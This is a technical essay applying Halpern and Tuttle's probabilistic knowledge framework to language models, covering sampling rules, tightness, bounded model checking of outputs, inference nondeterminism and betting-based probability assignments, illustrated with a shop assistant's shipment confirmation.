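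In the shop, S is 400 times as likely if the order has shipped as if it has not. An analyst who treats shipping as a choice can still report this ratio. With a forger, S is certain in both cases, so it provides no evidence. To convert the ratio into a probability, the analyst needs the prior probability p that the order has shipped. The probability that it has shipped given S is then p/(p + (1 − p)/400), which is 600/601 when p is 0.6 but only about 0.8 when p is 0.01. If the shop's records show how often orders have shipped by the time customers ask about them, the analyst has a good reason to treat shipping as chance, because treating it as a choice would ignore those records.

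### Assuming an unknown distribution

Halpern and Tuttle argue that assuming the inputs follow some unknown distribution gains nothing. In the coin example, let q be the unknown probability that the bit is . The probability of heads is then 1/2 + q/6. Since q could be anything from 0 to 1, this only shows that the probability of heads is between 1/2 and 2/3, which the two trees already show.

The same holds generally, because under any distribution over the adversaries, the probability of a fact is a weighted average of its probabilities in the separate trees. An observation changes the weights, but the result is still an average, so it lies between the smallest and largest tree probabilities. A guarantee that holds in every tree therefore holds under every distribution, and an analyst who knows nothing about the weights cannot guarantee more.

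Keeping the trees separate can also give a probability to an event that would otherwise lack one. In another of Halpern and Tuttle's examples, an agent receives a bit and tosses a coin that is fair whatever the bit is. It then performs an action if the toss matches the bit, with heads matching 1 and tails matching 0. If the analyst puts all four possible outcomes in one space without a distribution for the bit, heads and tails each have probability 1/2. The action occurs in two of the outcomes, "1 and heads" and "0 and tails", but the probabilities of heads and tails do not determine a probability for this pair. These probabilities are consistent with a bit that is always 1, always 0, or correlated with the coin. If the analyst instead fixes the bit before the toss, the action has probability 1/2 in each tree, so an observer who has seen neither the bit nor the coin knows that the probability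 of the action is 1/2.

### Should every choice have a prior?

Bayesians, who represent all uncertainty with probabilities, would say that the analyst should choose a prior for the forger too, instead of leaving the weights unknown. The analyst would base this prior on whatever information is available and revise it as evidence comes in. Halpern and O'Neill say it is standard in economics to assume a common prior, a single distribution that gives each agent's probabilities when conditioned on what that agent has observed.

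The shop example gives this view considerable support. As long as a forger is possible, the degree at S is 0.6, whether forgers control the tool for one order in ten or one in a billion. The minimum over trees has much the same fault that K had with the error run, because a remote possibility counts as much as a common one. A Bayesian who thinks that forgers control the tool for 1% of orders, regardless of whether those orders have shipped, gets a probability of about 0.992 at S. This figure seems more useful than 0.6 to a shop deciding whether its assistant should confirm shipment.

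A prior is only as reliable as the information used to choose it. Halpern and O'Neill consider a user who types in a string of words. The probability of each string depends on the user, and a teenager is unlikely to have the same distribution as an adult. An analyst who assumes one distribution for all users may get a precise answer that is wrong for most of them.

A prior can also hide failures on particular inputs. Suppose a primality test always gives the wrong answer for one large prime. If the inputs are drawn uniformly from a huge range, this fault barely affects the overall error rate. But someone who wants the test to fail can choose to submit that prime. A proof that covers each input separately would expose the fault. A Bayesian can answer that the prior should account for such people, but then the analyst has to predict which inputs they will choose, possibly in response to the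 analyst's own safeguards.

We therefore need the minimum over trees to claim that the system works whoever uses it. For a decision about an ordinary order, we need to judge how common forgers are, and refusing to do so amounts to preparing for the worst case. Anyone who reports a degree of knowledge should say which adversaries the minimum covers, since adding one adversary reduced it from 0.998 to 0.6.

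A middle way is to use a set of probability distributions instead of one. Halpern and O'Neill show that a collection of separate trees corresponds to a set of distributions on R. Every distribution in the set preserves the probabilities within each tree, but the distributions differ in how much weight they give each tree. Having no prior over the adversaries is therefore equivalent to allowing essentially every prior.

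An analyst with partial information can allow fewer adversaries. Suppose the shop's audits show that forgers control the tool for at most 5% of orders, again regardless of whether those orders have shipped. The probability that the order has shipped, given S, then lies between about 0.966 and 0.998. Even the lower figure is much higher than 0.6, and the analyst can calculate it without knowing the exact share of forged results.

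A Bayesian can reply that the 5% limit is itself a judgement, and that a range of probabilities may not determine what to do. If the shop wants its assistant to confirm shipment only when the probability is at least 0.98, that condition holds under some of the allowed distributions but not others, so the shop needs a further rule, such as acting on the lowest figure. A shop that cannot estimate the share of forgers any better can reasonably accept this, because a single prior would hide the fact that the decision depends on a guess.

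### Cells of runs

Later authors often express Halpern and Tuttle's construction as a partition, which divides R into non-overlapping sets called cells. Each cell has its own probability distribution, and the runs within it differ only through chance. In the security protocols that Halpern and colleagues study, an attacker may choose whom to attack and also make random moves. Each cell fixes the target, and its distribution covers the random moves. Halpern and colleagues avoid a single distribution on R because it would require a probability for each protocol the attacker might use.

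The theory does not determine how to divide the runs into cells. Halpern and O'Neill illustrate this with a system in which Bob types one of n words and the word appears on Alice's screen. With probability ε, a cosmic ray disturbs the transmission and Alice sees a word chosen at random from all n. If Bob's word is a choice, there are n cells, one for each word he might type. Each cell contains one run without a cosmic ray, with probability 1 − ε, and n runs with a cosmic ray, each with probability ε/n. Alternatively, the choice could be what kind of person is typing, such as a child, a teenager or an adult, with a separate distribution over words for each kind. There is then one cell for each kind of person, and Bob's word is a matter of chance within each cell.

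A similar division helps with the shop. Suppose that in normal weeks 60% of orders have shipped by the time customers ask about them, but only 20% have during a warehouse strike, and that the analyst has no idea how likely a strike is. The analyst can treat the strike as a choice and shipping as chance within each cell. With an honest tool, the probability after S that the order has shipped is 600/601 in a normal week and 0.2/0.202, or about 0.990, during a strike, so the model knows to degree 0.990 that the order has shipped. Treating shipping as the choice gave 0, so it is better to give the first adversary only the choices for which the analyst lacks probabilities.

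Not all later work uses several cells. *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic* (2015) uses a common prior over all the runs of a synchronous system. Zamir and Moses fix one adversary and study the resulting tree, so their agents also share a prior. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) studies a problem in which processes try to act together, and assigns probabilities from the adversary's perspective instead of the processes' own. A bound on the probability of failure in that logic therefore does not describe how confident any process is.

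If there are several cells, an agent may not know which probability applies to it. *A First-Order Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability* (2019) states two relevant conditions. Under the first, uniformity, an agent that gives a fact a probability of at least r also gives probability 1 to the claim that it does so. This holds within each cell because the points there with the same local state share one distribution. Under the second, stronger condition, the agent *knows* that it gives the fact this probability, which can fail when there is more than one cell. For example, suppose the tool is honest but the model cannot rule out a forger. When the model reads S, the probability that the order has shipped is about 0.998. The model does not know that this probability is above 0.99, because its local state would be the same in the forger's cell, where the probability is 0.6.

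## Randomness in sampling

The sampler's draws are the chance events with the best-defined probabilities in a conversation's computation tree, because the network computes a probability for every possible next token. A sampling rule usually adjusts these probabilities before picking a token, so the probabilities on the tree's branches differ from the network's. Two deployments could run the same weights on the same context but differ in which replies are possible, because they use different sampling rules.

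### From scores to tokens

At each step the network gives every token v in its vocabulary a score z_v. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and a setting called the temperature, T, controls how strongly it favours high scores:

> p_T(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 this is the model's own distribution, p. At other temperatures, the probability of a token is proportional to p(v)^(1/T), so a low temperature favours the likelier tokens and a high one evens out the differences. As T approaches 0, all the probability moves to the token with the highest score. Greedy decoding always picks that token, and people usually mean this when they speak of temperature zero.

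Truncation rules keep a set A of tokens at each step, drop the rest, and scale up what remains:

> q(v) = p(v) / Σ_{u in A} p(u) if v is in A, and q(v) = 0 otherwise.

In top-k sampling, A, the set of tokens that can be sampled, contains the k most probable tokens. In top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, A is the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, so its size varies from step to step. Under any of these rules, the probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the context and the tokens before it.

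*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced top-p sampling because sampling from the full distribution produced poor text. At each step, one to a thousand tokens hold most of the probability, but sampling still picks one of the many improbable tokens fairly often. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason why truncation helps. It proves that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability, meaning its probability in the language that the model imitates. This does not guarantee that the text is factually correct. For example, "shipped" can be a normal way to continue a reply about an order that is still in the warehouse.

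### Which replies remain possible

Suppose that, given S, the shop's model outputs "shipped" with probability 0.97 and "not shipped" with probability 0.03, where we treat each reply as a single token.

| Sampling rule | "shipped" | "not shipped" |
|---|---|---|
| temperature 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| temperature 0.5 | about 0.999 | about 0.001 |
| temperature 2 | about 0.85 | about 0.15 |
| temperature 1, top-p at 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
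| greedy | 1 | 0 |

Changing the temperature from 1 to 0.5 or 2 changes the weights of the runs but leaves both replies possible. Top-p at 0.95 removes "not shipped" from the support, because "shipped" alone exceeds the threshold. "The model will say 'shipped'" then holds in every continuation, so the model knows it after reading S. At temperature 0.5 the model knows this only to degree 0.999, so by the clause for K it does not know it.

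If the software combines temperature and top-p, their order also matters. If it applies temperature 2 first, "shipped" has a probability of 0.85, so top-p at 0.95 keeps both replies. If it applies top-p first, only "shipped" is left and the temperature makes no difference.

All of this concerns what the model will output. Its knowledge about the order stays the same, because in this example the draws affect neither the parcel nor the tool. If the tool is honest, the model still knows to degree 600/601 that the order has shipped.

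The sampling rule affects what the model can reliably do. Moses's argument about the cash machine applies to a random sampler only in modified form. If the model has any chance of saying "shipped" on reading S, and the draw is independent of the parcel, then some run contains both the tool error and that reply. A shop that never allows a false confirmation must therefore give "shipped" zero probability at S, unless it can exclude the error run. A low but nonzero probability makes a violation rarer but still possible.

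A real model can give many more replies than the two in the example. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) point out in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that softmax gives every token a positive probability, so every finite text has a positive probability in every context. Rounding aside, a model that samples from its full distribution could therefore give any reply, however absurd. To claim that a model cannot give a particular reply, we need truncation or some other filter that rules it out.

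### Replies that never end

A model stops when it picks a special end token. If it never picks one, the run contains an endless reply, so the probabilities of all finite replies may add up to less than 1. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, call a model tight if endless texts have total probability zero, which means the probabilities of finite texts add up to 1.

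A language model may never stop, even if its probabilities add up to 1 at every step. In one example with two tokens, a and b, the model starts by adding an a with probability 0.7, adding a b with probability 0.2, or stopping with probability 0.1. These probabilities stay the same until it produces a b, after which it can only produce more b's. The finite texts are therefore strings of a's, and their probabilities add up to 0.1 + 0.07 + 0.049 + ... = 1/3. With probability 2/3, the model produces a b and never stops.

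A language model is tight if the text it generates ends with probability 1. Giving the end token a positive probability at every step does not guarantee this. Let p(t) be the probability that the model stops at step t if it has not stopped earlier. Du and colleagues show that a model is tight if and only if p(t) is 1 at some step or the sum p(1) + p(2) + p(3) + ... is infinite. If p(t) = 1/(t + 1), the sum is infinite, so the model is tight. If p(t) = 1/(eᵗ + 1), which shrinks exponentially, the sum is finite, and in their example the finite texts have a total probability of only about 0.70.

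Du and colleagues prove that any transformer language model with a fixed number of layers is tight. Its internal values stay within fixed bounds however long the text grows, so the probability of the end token never falls below some positive constant c. The chance of continuing past n tokens is then at most (1 − c)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

This proof applies to sampling from the full distribution, and its conclusion can fail under truncation. Welleck and colleagues construct a tight model in which the end token always ranks last. Any rule that drops at least one token at each step then drops the end token, so the reply goes on forever with probability 1. Their experiments with trained networks also produced replies far longer than anything in the training data. They fix the problem by keeping the end token in A at every step, whatever its rank.

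When runs can be endless, a model can also assign probability 1 to an event without knowing that it will happen. Suppose a model stops with probability 1/2 at every step. It is tight, but the run in which it never stops is still a path through the tree, and every branch on that path has positive probability. If R contains this run, the model assigns probability 1 to its reply ending but does not know that it will end. An analyst could delete this run, but could not make it a general rule to delete runs with probability zero. Du and colleagues give the example of a coin tossed forever, where every particular sequence of heads and tails has probability zero but one of them has to occur.

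In practice, services stop a reply after some maximum number of tokens, L, so every run ends and the tree is finite. The limit also merges all replies that share their first L tokens, which can change the meaning of a reply. For example, "Your order has shipped, according to a tracker that may be out of date" becomes an unqualified confirmation if the limit falls after "shipped". An analyst who leaves the limit out of the run space would miss that confirmation.

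### Searching the tree

Even a finite tree is usually far too large to write out. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five tokens. Several groups have built parts of such trees and calculated the probability that a model's output has some property. They treat generation as a Markov chain, a system in which the probability of moving to any next state depends only on the current state. Each state is the whole text so far, so the next token can still depend on everything before it.

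*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) describes a tool called LLMChecker. At each step, the tool keeps the most probable tokens, up to a maximum of k, until their total probability reaches a threshold α. It sends the remaining probability to a terminal state and does not examine what might follow the discarded tokens. Unlike a top-p sampler, it does not scale up the probabilities of the tokens it keeps. The user supplies a way of scoring texts, such as counting gendered words, and a standard model checker then computes the probability of reaching a text with a given score.

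Gross and colleagues first found that the three most probable tokens of Google's Gemma models had a total probability above 0.9, averaged over 153 prompts. They then had several models continue "The player won because" for five tokens, with α = 0.8 and k = 15. For Mistral-7B, the tool built about 255,000 states and calculated a probability of 0.0365 that the text would lean towards male terms and 0.0030 that it would lean towards female terms.

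These figures are lower bounds on the probabilities without truncation. If k never cuts the set short, each step keeps at least 80% of the probability, so five steps keep at least 0.8⁵, or 33%. Up to 67% may go unexamined, so the true probability behind the figure of 0.0365 could be as high as 0.71. The real gap may be much smaller. In a test with Gemma-2B over two tokens, raising k from 9 to 32,000 changed the result only from 0.004 to 0.005. But a result of zero from LLMChecker means only that it found no such text among the paths it kept.

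In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) keep track of the discarded probability. Their main test case is a small model based on GPT-2 that takes a description of a machine part and outputs a plan of the operations needed to make it. There are 7,840 possible descriptions and 53 tokens. They trained eight versions of the model on between 1% and 70% of the data. For the versions trained on 15% or more, greedy decoding gave the reference plan for every part in the test set.

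Their program discards tokens with a probability below 0.5% and paths whose total probability falls below 0.0001, and cuts off plans at 20 tokens. If P_D is the probability of some desirable property on the complete paths it keeps, and u is the probability it discarded or cut off, then the model's true probability P satisfies

> P_D ≤ P ≤ P_D + u.

The lower bound holds because every path kept is a real path with its original probability. The upper bound covers the case where every discarded path has the property.

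On average, the version trained on 15% of the data put 9.3% of its probability on discarded paths, and the version trained on 70% put 2.6% there. Greedy decoding never follows these paths, so the accuracy score doesn't reflect them, but a sampler sometimes follows them. Spieker and colleagues also checked whether plans followed a manufacturing rule to shape the part first and finish its surface last. They found a plan with a probability of 0.0035 that broke this rule by starting with a finishing step, but it came from the version trained on 1% of the data, which was right for only 47.8% of the parts. In the versions with perfect accuracy, none of the kept paths broke the rule.

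The discarded paths could still contain violations. Spieker and colleagues attribute most of the remaining probability to valid alternative plans, each too improbable to keep, but their program does not classify those plans. They acknowledge that finding no violation does not guarantee that there are none. The evidence therefore supports the claim that perfect test accuracy can leave several per cent of a model's probability unexamined, but does not show that the accurate models would break the rule.

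Larger vocabularies make the problem worse. Spieker and colleagues applied the same method to a model that writes chemical formulas as text, with a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. For the 90 prompts where they found at least one valid molecule, complete formulas accounted for only about 25% of the probability on average, and about two-thirds of that went to chemically impossible formulas. The other 75% of the probability was on paths the program had discarded or cut off.

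A more efficient search spends its effort where the probability is. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, present a program that repeatedly takes the most probable unresolved text. If the text is complete, the program checks whether it has the desired property. If not, the program runs the network once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens. At any moment,

The probability that a sampled text has the property is at least the total probability of the complete texts found to have it, and at most 1 minus the total probability of the complete texts found to lack it.

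The gap between the bounds equals the probability still unresolved. For the property "says 'shipped'" at temperature 1, the bounds for the shop's model start at 0 and 1. Running the network once and checking "shipped" raises the lower bound to 0.97. Checking "not shipped" then lowers the upper bound to 0.97 as well.

To keep larger cases manageable, the program also discards improbable tokens, but it adds their probability to the upper bound. It normally stops once every unresolved text has a probability below some tolerance. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can reach a given tolerance with fewer runs of the network. Many unresolved texts together can still leave a wide gap between the bounds. For replies of up to 32 tokens from the model Qwen3-4B, with a tolerance of 0.001, the average lower and upper bounds on the probability of a non-toxic reply were 0.684 and 0.908.

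Even so, BEAVER's search does better than random sampling. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable reply is below 0.9. On the toxicity prompts, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a method that drew complete replies at random and added up the probabilities of the distinct ones. On a test of insecure code, it proved only 1.2 times as many. BEAVER needs the model's token probabilities, so an outsider cannot apply it to a model that provides only text.

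The guarantee also covers only sampling at temperature 1, so it does not apply to a shop that uses top-p at 0.95. At each step, top-p either removes a token or raises its probability by a factor of at most 1/0.95. Over 32 tokens, these factors can multiply to about 5.2. A harmful reply with a probability of 2% at temperature 1 could therefore have a probability of about 10% in the shop, or zero if top-p removes one of its tokens. Building the tree with the shop's own sampling rule fixes this. Spieker and colleagues observe that their bounds hold at any fixed temperature because each step still has a definite distribution, and the same reasoning applies to top-p.

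### Is temperature zero deterministic?

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) notes that practitioners have long seen the same prompt produce different outputs at temperature zero, even though greedy decoding should leave a single path for each prompt. The differences start with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of operations can affect a sum. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

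In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post from September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab argue that the order of additions varies mainly because of batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number in a batch depends on how busy the server is. When the batch size changes, the software may add up the numbers in a different order (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). The same batch gives the same result every time, but users do not control which batch their request joins. He and colleagues reject the common assumption that the main cause is a graphics processor running many calculations at once, which finish in an unpredictable order. They observe, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025) in *11th September 2025*, that the usual computation contains no step whose result depends on which calculation finishes first.

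Rounding differences are too small to turn 0.03 into the larger of the shop's two probabilities, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied. Once one token differs, the contexts differ and the replies can diverge. Rounding can also affect truncation. If "shipped" had a probability of almost exactly 0.95, a rounding difference could decide whether top-p keeps "not shipped", and so whether that token's probability is 0.05 or 0. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats the problem as a shift in token probabilities, which can matter at any temperature.

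In an experiment at temperature zero, He and colleagues got 80 different completions of one prompt from standard server software. When they replaced the relevant routines with ones that add in the same order for every batch size, all the completions were identical. These routines are slower. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed deterministic results forced its whole batch through the slower routines and cut the server's output by 56%.

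Factors other than batch size can also affect the results. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, requests ran one at a time, so other users could not affect the batch. The results could still depend on whether the server had stored its earlier work on the start of the prompt, because this changes how many tokens it processes at once.

An analyst has to decide whether such variation is chance or a choice in Halpern and Tuttle's sense. Suppose a model gives two replies almost equal probability, and greedy decoding produces "shipped" when the server is quiet and "not shipped" when it is busy. If the server is busy 10% of the time according to its records, the analyst can treat the load as chance, and the probability of "shipped" is 0.9. If the load is a choice, there is one tree for each load, and "shipped" has probability 1 in the quiet tree and 0 in the busy one, so the model knows to degree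 0 that it will say "shipped".

For ordinary use, the server's load is better treated as random than as someone's choice when the operator has records of it. But an analyst who treats the load as independent noise would miss its connection to the orders. During a warehouse strike, more customers may ask about their orders, so the server is busier when fewer orders have shipped. Someone could also flood the server with requests to change the batches, and to give a guarantee against that person, the analyst has to treat the load as a choice. If the analyst leaves the load out and puts one path in the tree, the run space omits replies that the real system produces.

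If the local state consists of the model's activations, server load also affects the knowledge we attribute to the model. Two points with the same context can have different activations because their batches differed, so the activations may carry information about how busy the server is. *Beyond Reproducibility* raises the similar possibility that outsiders might use such variation to learn about a provider's hardware, batch size or load.

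### Who could know the seed

Above temperature zero, the sampler needs random numbers. Software usually gets them from a pseudo-random generator, which computes a long sequence of random-looking numbers from one starting number, the seed. If the arithmetic is reproducible, the seed and the prompt together determine the entire reply. *The Token Not Taken* distinguishes these two conditions: fixing the seed removes variation due to sampling, but not variation due to batches.

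If the server picks each seed unpredictably and nobody looks at it, the analyst can treat the draws as chance and use the probabilities in the table. If a caller chooses the seed, each choice gives a tree with only one path, and the caller could try seeds until one produces "not shipped". The server's operator could also know the seed, and so could anyone who reads a log that records it. If the generator is weak, an observer might work out the seed from earlier outputs. A customer who sees only the chat normally has no access to the seed.

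The model's context does not contain the seed, but it does contain the tokens that the seed produced. Suppose that the seed has 64 bits and that the weights and the arithmetic are fixed. Each token rules out the seeds that would have produced a different one. A token that had probability 1/2 rules out about half of those remaining, so after a little more than 64 such tokens, probably only one seed is left. By the clause for K, the model then knows the seed and every remaining word of its reply, in the same sense that it knows the factors of a huge number. If an analyst instead models the draws as independent coin tosses, the model does not know what it will say next. Independent draws are the better choice for most questions about a model, because the knowledge added by modeling the seed itself is of no use to a system that cannot extract it.

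## The opponent's knowledge: the second adversary

Once the first adversary is fixed, every run in a tree has a definite probability, but the probability an agent should give a fact partway through a run is less obvious. Halpern and Tuttle illustrate this with a fair coin that has already landed. One agent tossed it and saw the result, and a second agent did not see it.

The second agent has learned nothing since the toss, so it might still give heads a probability of 1/2. But the coin has already landed, so one could also say that the probability is now either 0 or 1 and that the agent doesn't know which. The University of Dundee's *3.12 Example*, a page about a similar guessing game, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Before a toss there is aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness in what will happen. After it there is only epistemic uncertainty, because one player knows the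 outcome and the other does not.

For Halpern and Tuttle, the right probability depends on who is offering a bet. Suppose the second agent is offered a bet that costs one dollar and returns two if the coin shows heads. If the offer comes from someone who hasn't seen the coin, the bet is fair and the right probability is 1/2. If it comes from the agent who tossed the coin, that agent may offer the bet only when the coin shows tails, and the second agent would then lose every time. The opponent offering the bet is the second adversary, and the probability that is safe to use depends on what this opponent knows.

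### Four ways to assign probabilities

An analyst finds the probability at a point (r, m) by taking the same ratio of weights as before, but can choose which points of the tree to count. Halpern and Tuttle compare four sets of points for a synchronous system.

| Assignment | Points in the set | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | all points of the tree at time m | judging a procedure as a whole |
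| Posterior | those where the agent has the same local state | an opponent who knows no more than the agent |
| Joint with j | those where the agent and j both have the same local states | opponent j |
| Future | those that share the whole past up to time m | an opponent who knows everything that has happened |

The future set is a subset of the joint set, because every agent has the same local state at two points with the same past. The joint set is a subset of the posterior set, which is a subset of the prior set. Under any of the four assignments, an agent knows φ to degree α if the probability assigned to φ is at least α at every point the agent considers possible. The degrees given earlier for the shop's model, such as 600/601 after reading S, use the posterior assignment.

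A fair die shows how the four assignments can differ. The die has landed, the agent has not seen it, and an opponent has learned only whether the number is at most 3. The prior and posterior probabilities that the number is even are both 1/2. The joint probability is 1/3 if the number is low, because only one of 1, 2 and 3 is even, and 2/3 if it is high. The future probability is 0 or 1. The agent therefore knows that the number is even to degree 1/2 under the posterior assignment, 1/3 under the joint one and 0 under the future one.

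Unlike the others, the prior ignores what the agent has learned. If the agent looks at the die and sees a 4, the prior probability of an even number is still 1/2. When the shop's tool returns N, the prior probability that the order has shipped is still 0.6, although the model's input now shows that it has not. The prior is therefore a poor guide to any single decision, but people usually report it when they give a system's success rate.

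### When a bet is safe

Halpern and Tuttle justify the joint assignment with a betting game. Opponent j names a payoff b for a one-dollar bet on φ. The agent can either decline or pay one dollar and get back b dollars if φ is true and nothing otherwise. The agent accepts whenever b is at least 1/α. Opponent j can choose payoffs by any rule that depends only on j's local state.

Accepting is safe if, whatever rule j uses, the agent does not lose on average in any tree it considers possible. The main theorem then says:

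> Accepting every bet on φ with a payoff of at least 1/α is safe against j if and only if the agent knows φ to degree α under the joint assignment with j.

To see why, take one tree and group the points the agent considers possible by j's local state. Within a group, j always makes the same offer. Suppose φ has a probability of at least α in every group. Whenever the agent accepts, the payoff is at least 1/α, so the agent gets back at least (1/α) × α = 1 dollar on average, which covers the stake. Since the agent doesn't lose money on average in any group, it doesn't lose money on average across all of them.

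Suppose that φ has a probability below α in one group. Opponent j can offer exactly 1/α in that group and a payoff too low to accept in every other group. The agent then accepts only in that group, where it gets back less than a dollar on average. It can't protect itself by declining there, because its local state is the same in every group.

In the die example, an agent that uses the posterior probability of 1/2 accepts a payoff of two dollars for each dollar staked. If the opponent offers this bet only when the number is low, the agent gets back 2/3 of a dollar on average for each dollar staked. If the agent insists on three dollars, on average it breaks even on low numbers and doubles its money on high ones. No payoff is large enough to be safe against an opponent who has seen the die, because that opponent can offer the bet only when the agent will lose.

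A second theorem covers the case where an agent knows that the probability of φ lies between α and β. The agent can use α to determine which bets on φ are safe. It can use 1 − β, the lower bound on the probability that φ is false, to determine which bets against φ are safe. Halpern and Tuttle show that the interval stays the same or widens as the opponent learns more. For the die, it runs from 1/2 to 1/2 against an ignorant opponent, from 1/3 to 2/3 against one who knows whether the number is low, and from 0 to 1 against one who has seen the number.

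This follows because a better-informed opponent splits each group into smaller ones. The probability in the larger group is a weighted average of the probabilities in the smaller groups, so any range that contains all of them also contains the average. A range that is safe against a better-informed opponent is therefore safe against a worse-informed one. The argument does not extend to the prior assignment, which averages over points the agent has already ruled out. After the model reads S, the posterior probability of shipment is exactly 600/601, but the prior probability is 0.6.

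### Two generals

Halpern and Tuttle apply the assignments to the standard problem of coordinated attack. Two generals want to attack at the same time or not at all, and can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The only protocols that guarantee coordination in every run are those in which the generals never attack. The generals might accept coordination with a probability of at least 0.99, but this requirement can mean several things.

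In the first protocol, General A tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, A sends ten messengers to General B, and the enemy captures each independently with probability 1/2. B then sends back one messenger, who faces the same risk of capture, to report whether any of A's messengers arrived. A attacks if the coin landed heads, whatever B reports. B attacks if at least one of A's messengers arrived. The second protocol is the same except that B sends no report.

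Under either protocol, coordination fails only if the coin lands heads and the enemy captures all ten messengers, which has probability 1/2 × 1/1024 = 1/2048. But in the first protocol, A may receive B's report that no messenger arrived, and A then attacks while certain that B will not.

This cannot happen in the second protocol. After heads, A gives coordination a probability of 1023/1024. If a messenger reaches B, B is certain that both will attack. If B hears nothing, either the coin landed tails, with prior probability 1024/2048, or it landed heads and all the messengers were lost, with prior probability 1/2048. B therefore gives coordination a probability of 1024/1025.

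| Protocol | Probability of coordination over all runs | Lowest posterior degree | Lowest degree against the other general |
|---|---|---|---|
| B reports back | 2047/2048 | 0 | 0 |
| B does not report back | 2047/2048 | 1023/1024 | 0 |

The last column is 0 even for the second protocol, because each general knows something the other doesn't. If the coin landed heads and B has heard nothing, A and B together know enough to conclude that the attack will fail. B could safely bet on coordination against a third party who knows no more than B, but not against A. Under the future assignment, success has probability 0 or 1 once each messenger has either been caught or got through, so a guarantee of 0.99 at every point would require success in every run.

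A protocol can have an excellent success rate over runs and still waste information that arrives during them. Here, A ignores B's report. If A instead called off the attack on hearing that nobody arrived, coordination would fail only when the enemy also captured B's messenger, which would halve the probability of failure to 1/4096. No general would then act while certain of failure.

### Probabilities from the adversary's side

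*An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (June 2026) studies a harder version of the problem, in which captures have no probabilities. An adversary chooses the processes' inputs and which messages get lost. The processes can toss coins, and the adversary cannot see the results. The probabilities in the analysis come from these coin tosses.

The protocol, by Varghese and Lynch, lasts R rounds. At the start, one process picks a random number k from 1 to R, called the key, and includes it in its messages. Each process also tracks its level. It reaches level 1 when it has heard from all the others, directly or through another process, and so knows every input. It reaches level 2 when it knows that all the others have reached level 1, and so on. A process attacks if it knows that every input favours attacking and its level is at least k.

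Suppose lost messages leave two processes at levels 6 and 5. They disagree only if the key is exactly 6, which has probability 1/R. The adversary cannot do better, because it must choose which messages to lose without seeing the key. The paper also proves that no protocol can bring the adversary's best chance below 1/R, which improves an earlier bound of 1/(R + 1). A process's probability of attacking must rise from 0 when no messages arrive to 1 when all do. The proof links these two cases by R steps, each of which can raise that probability by at most the permitted chance of disagreement.

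In Halpern and Tuttle's terms, this is a guarantee under the prior assignment, with a separate tree for each choice of inputs and lost messages. A process's own confidence can be much lower. With ten rounds, the probability of disagreement is at most 1/10 in every tree. But suppose a process finishes at level 6 and knows that the key is 6. It attacks, although the other process may have reached only level 5. Disagreement is certain in the tree where the other process stopped at level 5, given that the key is 6. The first process therefore knows to degree 0 that the two will agree. These figures are consistent because the adversary chooses without seeing the key and the process acts after seeing it.

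### Confidence at the moment of acting

A success rate over runs constrains the agent's average posterior probability, though we can infer little from it about any single point. Zamir and Moses study an agent that takes an action at most once per run, and a condition that should hold when the agent acts. They prove that the agent's posterior probability for the condition when it acts, averaged over the runs in which it acts, equals the probability that the condition holds when it acts.

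In their example of Alice's two messages to Bob, Bob also replies "Yes" if he has received at least one and "No" otherwise, and his reply has the same 0.1 chance of getting lost. As in the first attack protocol, Alice fires whatever he reports. Bob fires if he has received a message. Given that Alice has started the procedure, she is in one of three states when she fires:

| What Alice has received | Probability | Her probability that Bob fires |
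|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.891 | 1 |
| nothing | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| "No" | 0.009 | 0 |

The average is 0.891 + 0.099 + 0 = 0.99, which is also how often both fire when Alice does. So the procedure meets a requirement of 0.95, even though in 0.9% of cases Alice fires while certain that Bob will not.

An agent with a high success rate must therefore usually be confident when it acts. If the rate is 1 − ε², then with probability at least 1 − ε the agent gives the condition a probability of at least 1 − ε when it acts. This is because the agent's doubt (one minus the probability it gives the condition) averages only ε², so it cannot exceed ε with probability more than ε. For example, an agent with a success rate of 99% has a confidence of at least 0.9 in at least 90% of the runs in which it acts.

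An agent can meet a required success rate even if its confidence rarely reaches that rate. Zamir and Moses construct a system in which an agent can meet a requirement of 0.95 with a confidence of about 0.949 in 99% of runs and complete confidence in the other 1%. They contrast rules about success rates with the rule that a judge may convict only when convinced beyond reasonable doubt, which applies to each verdict separately. Under that rule, a court's high overall accuracy would not justify convicting a defendant it believed innocent.

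The theorem about averages needs an independence condition because a random action can affect whether the fact is true. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to choose between two actions, and the fact is that it does not take the first action. Just before the choice, the agent assigns this fact probability 1/2, but the fact is false whenever it takes the first action. Zamir and Moses show that this problem cannot arise if the agent's local state determines the action, or if past events have already settled the fact.

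### After a sampling error

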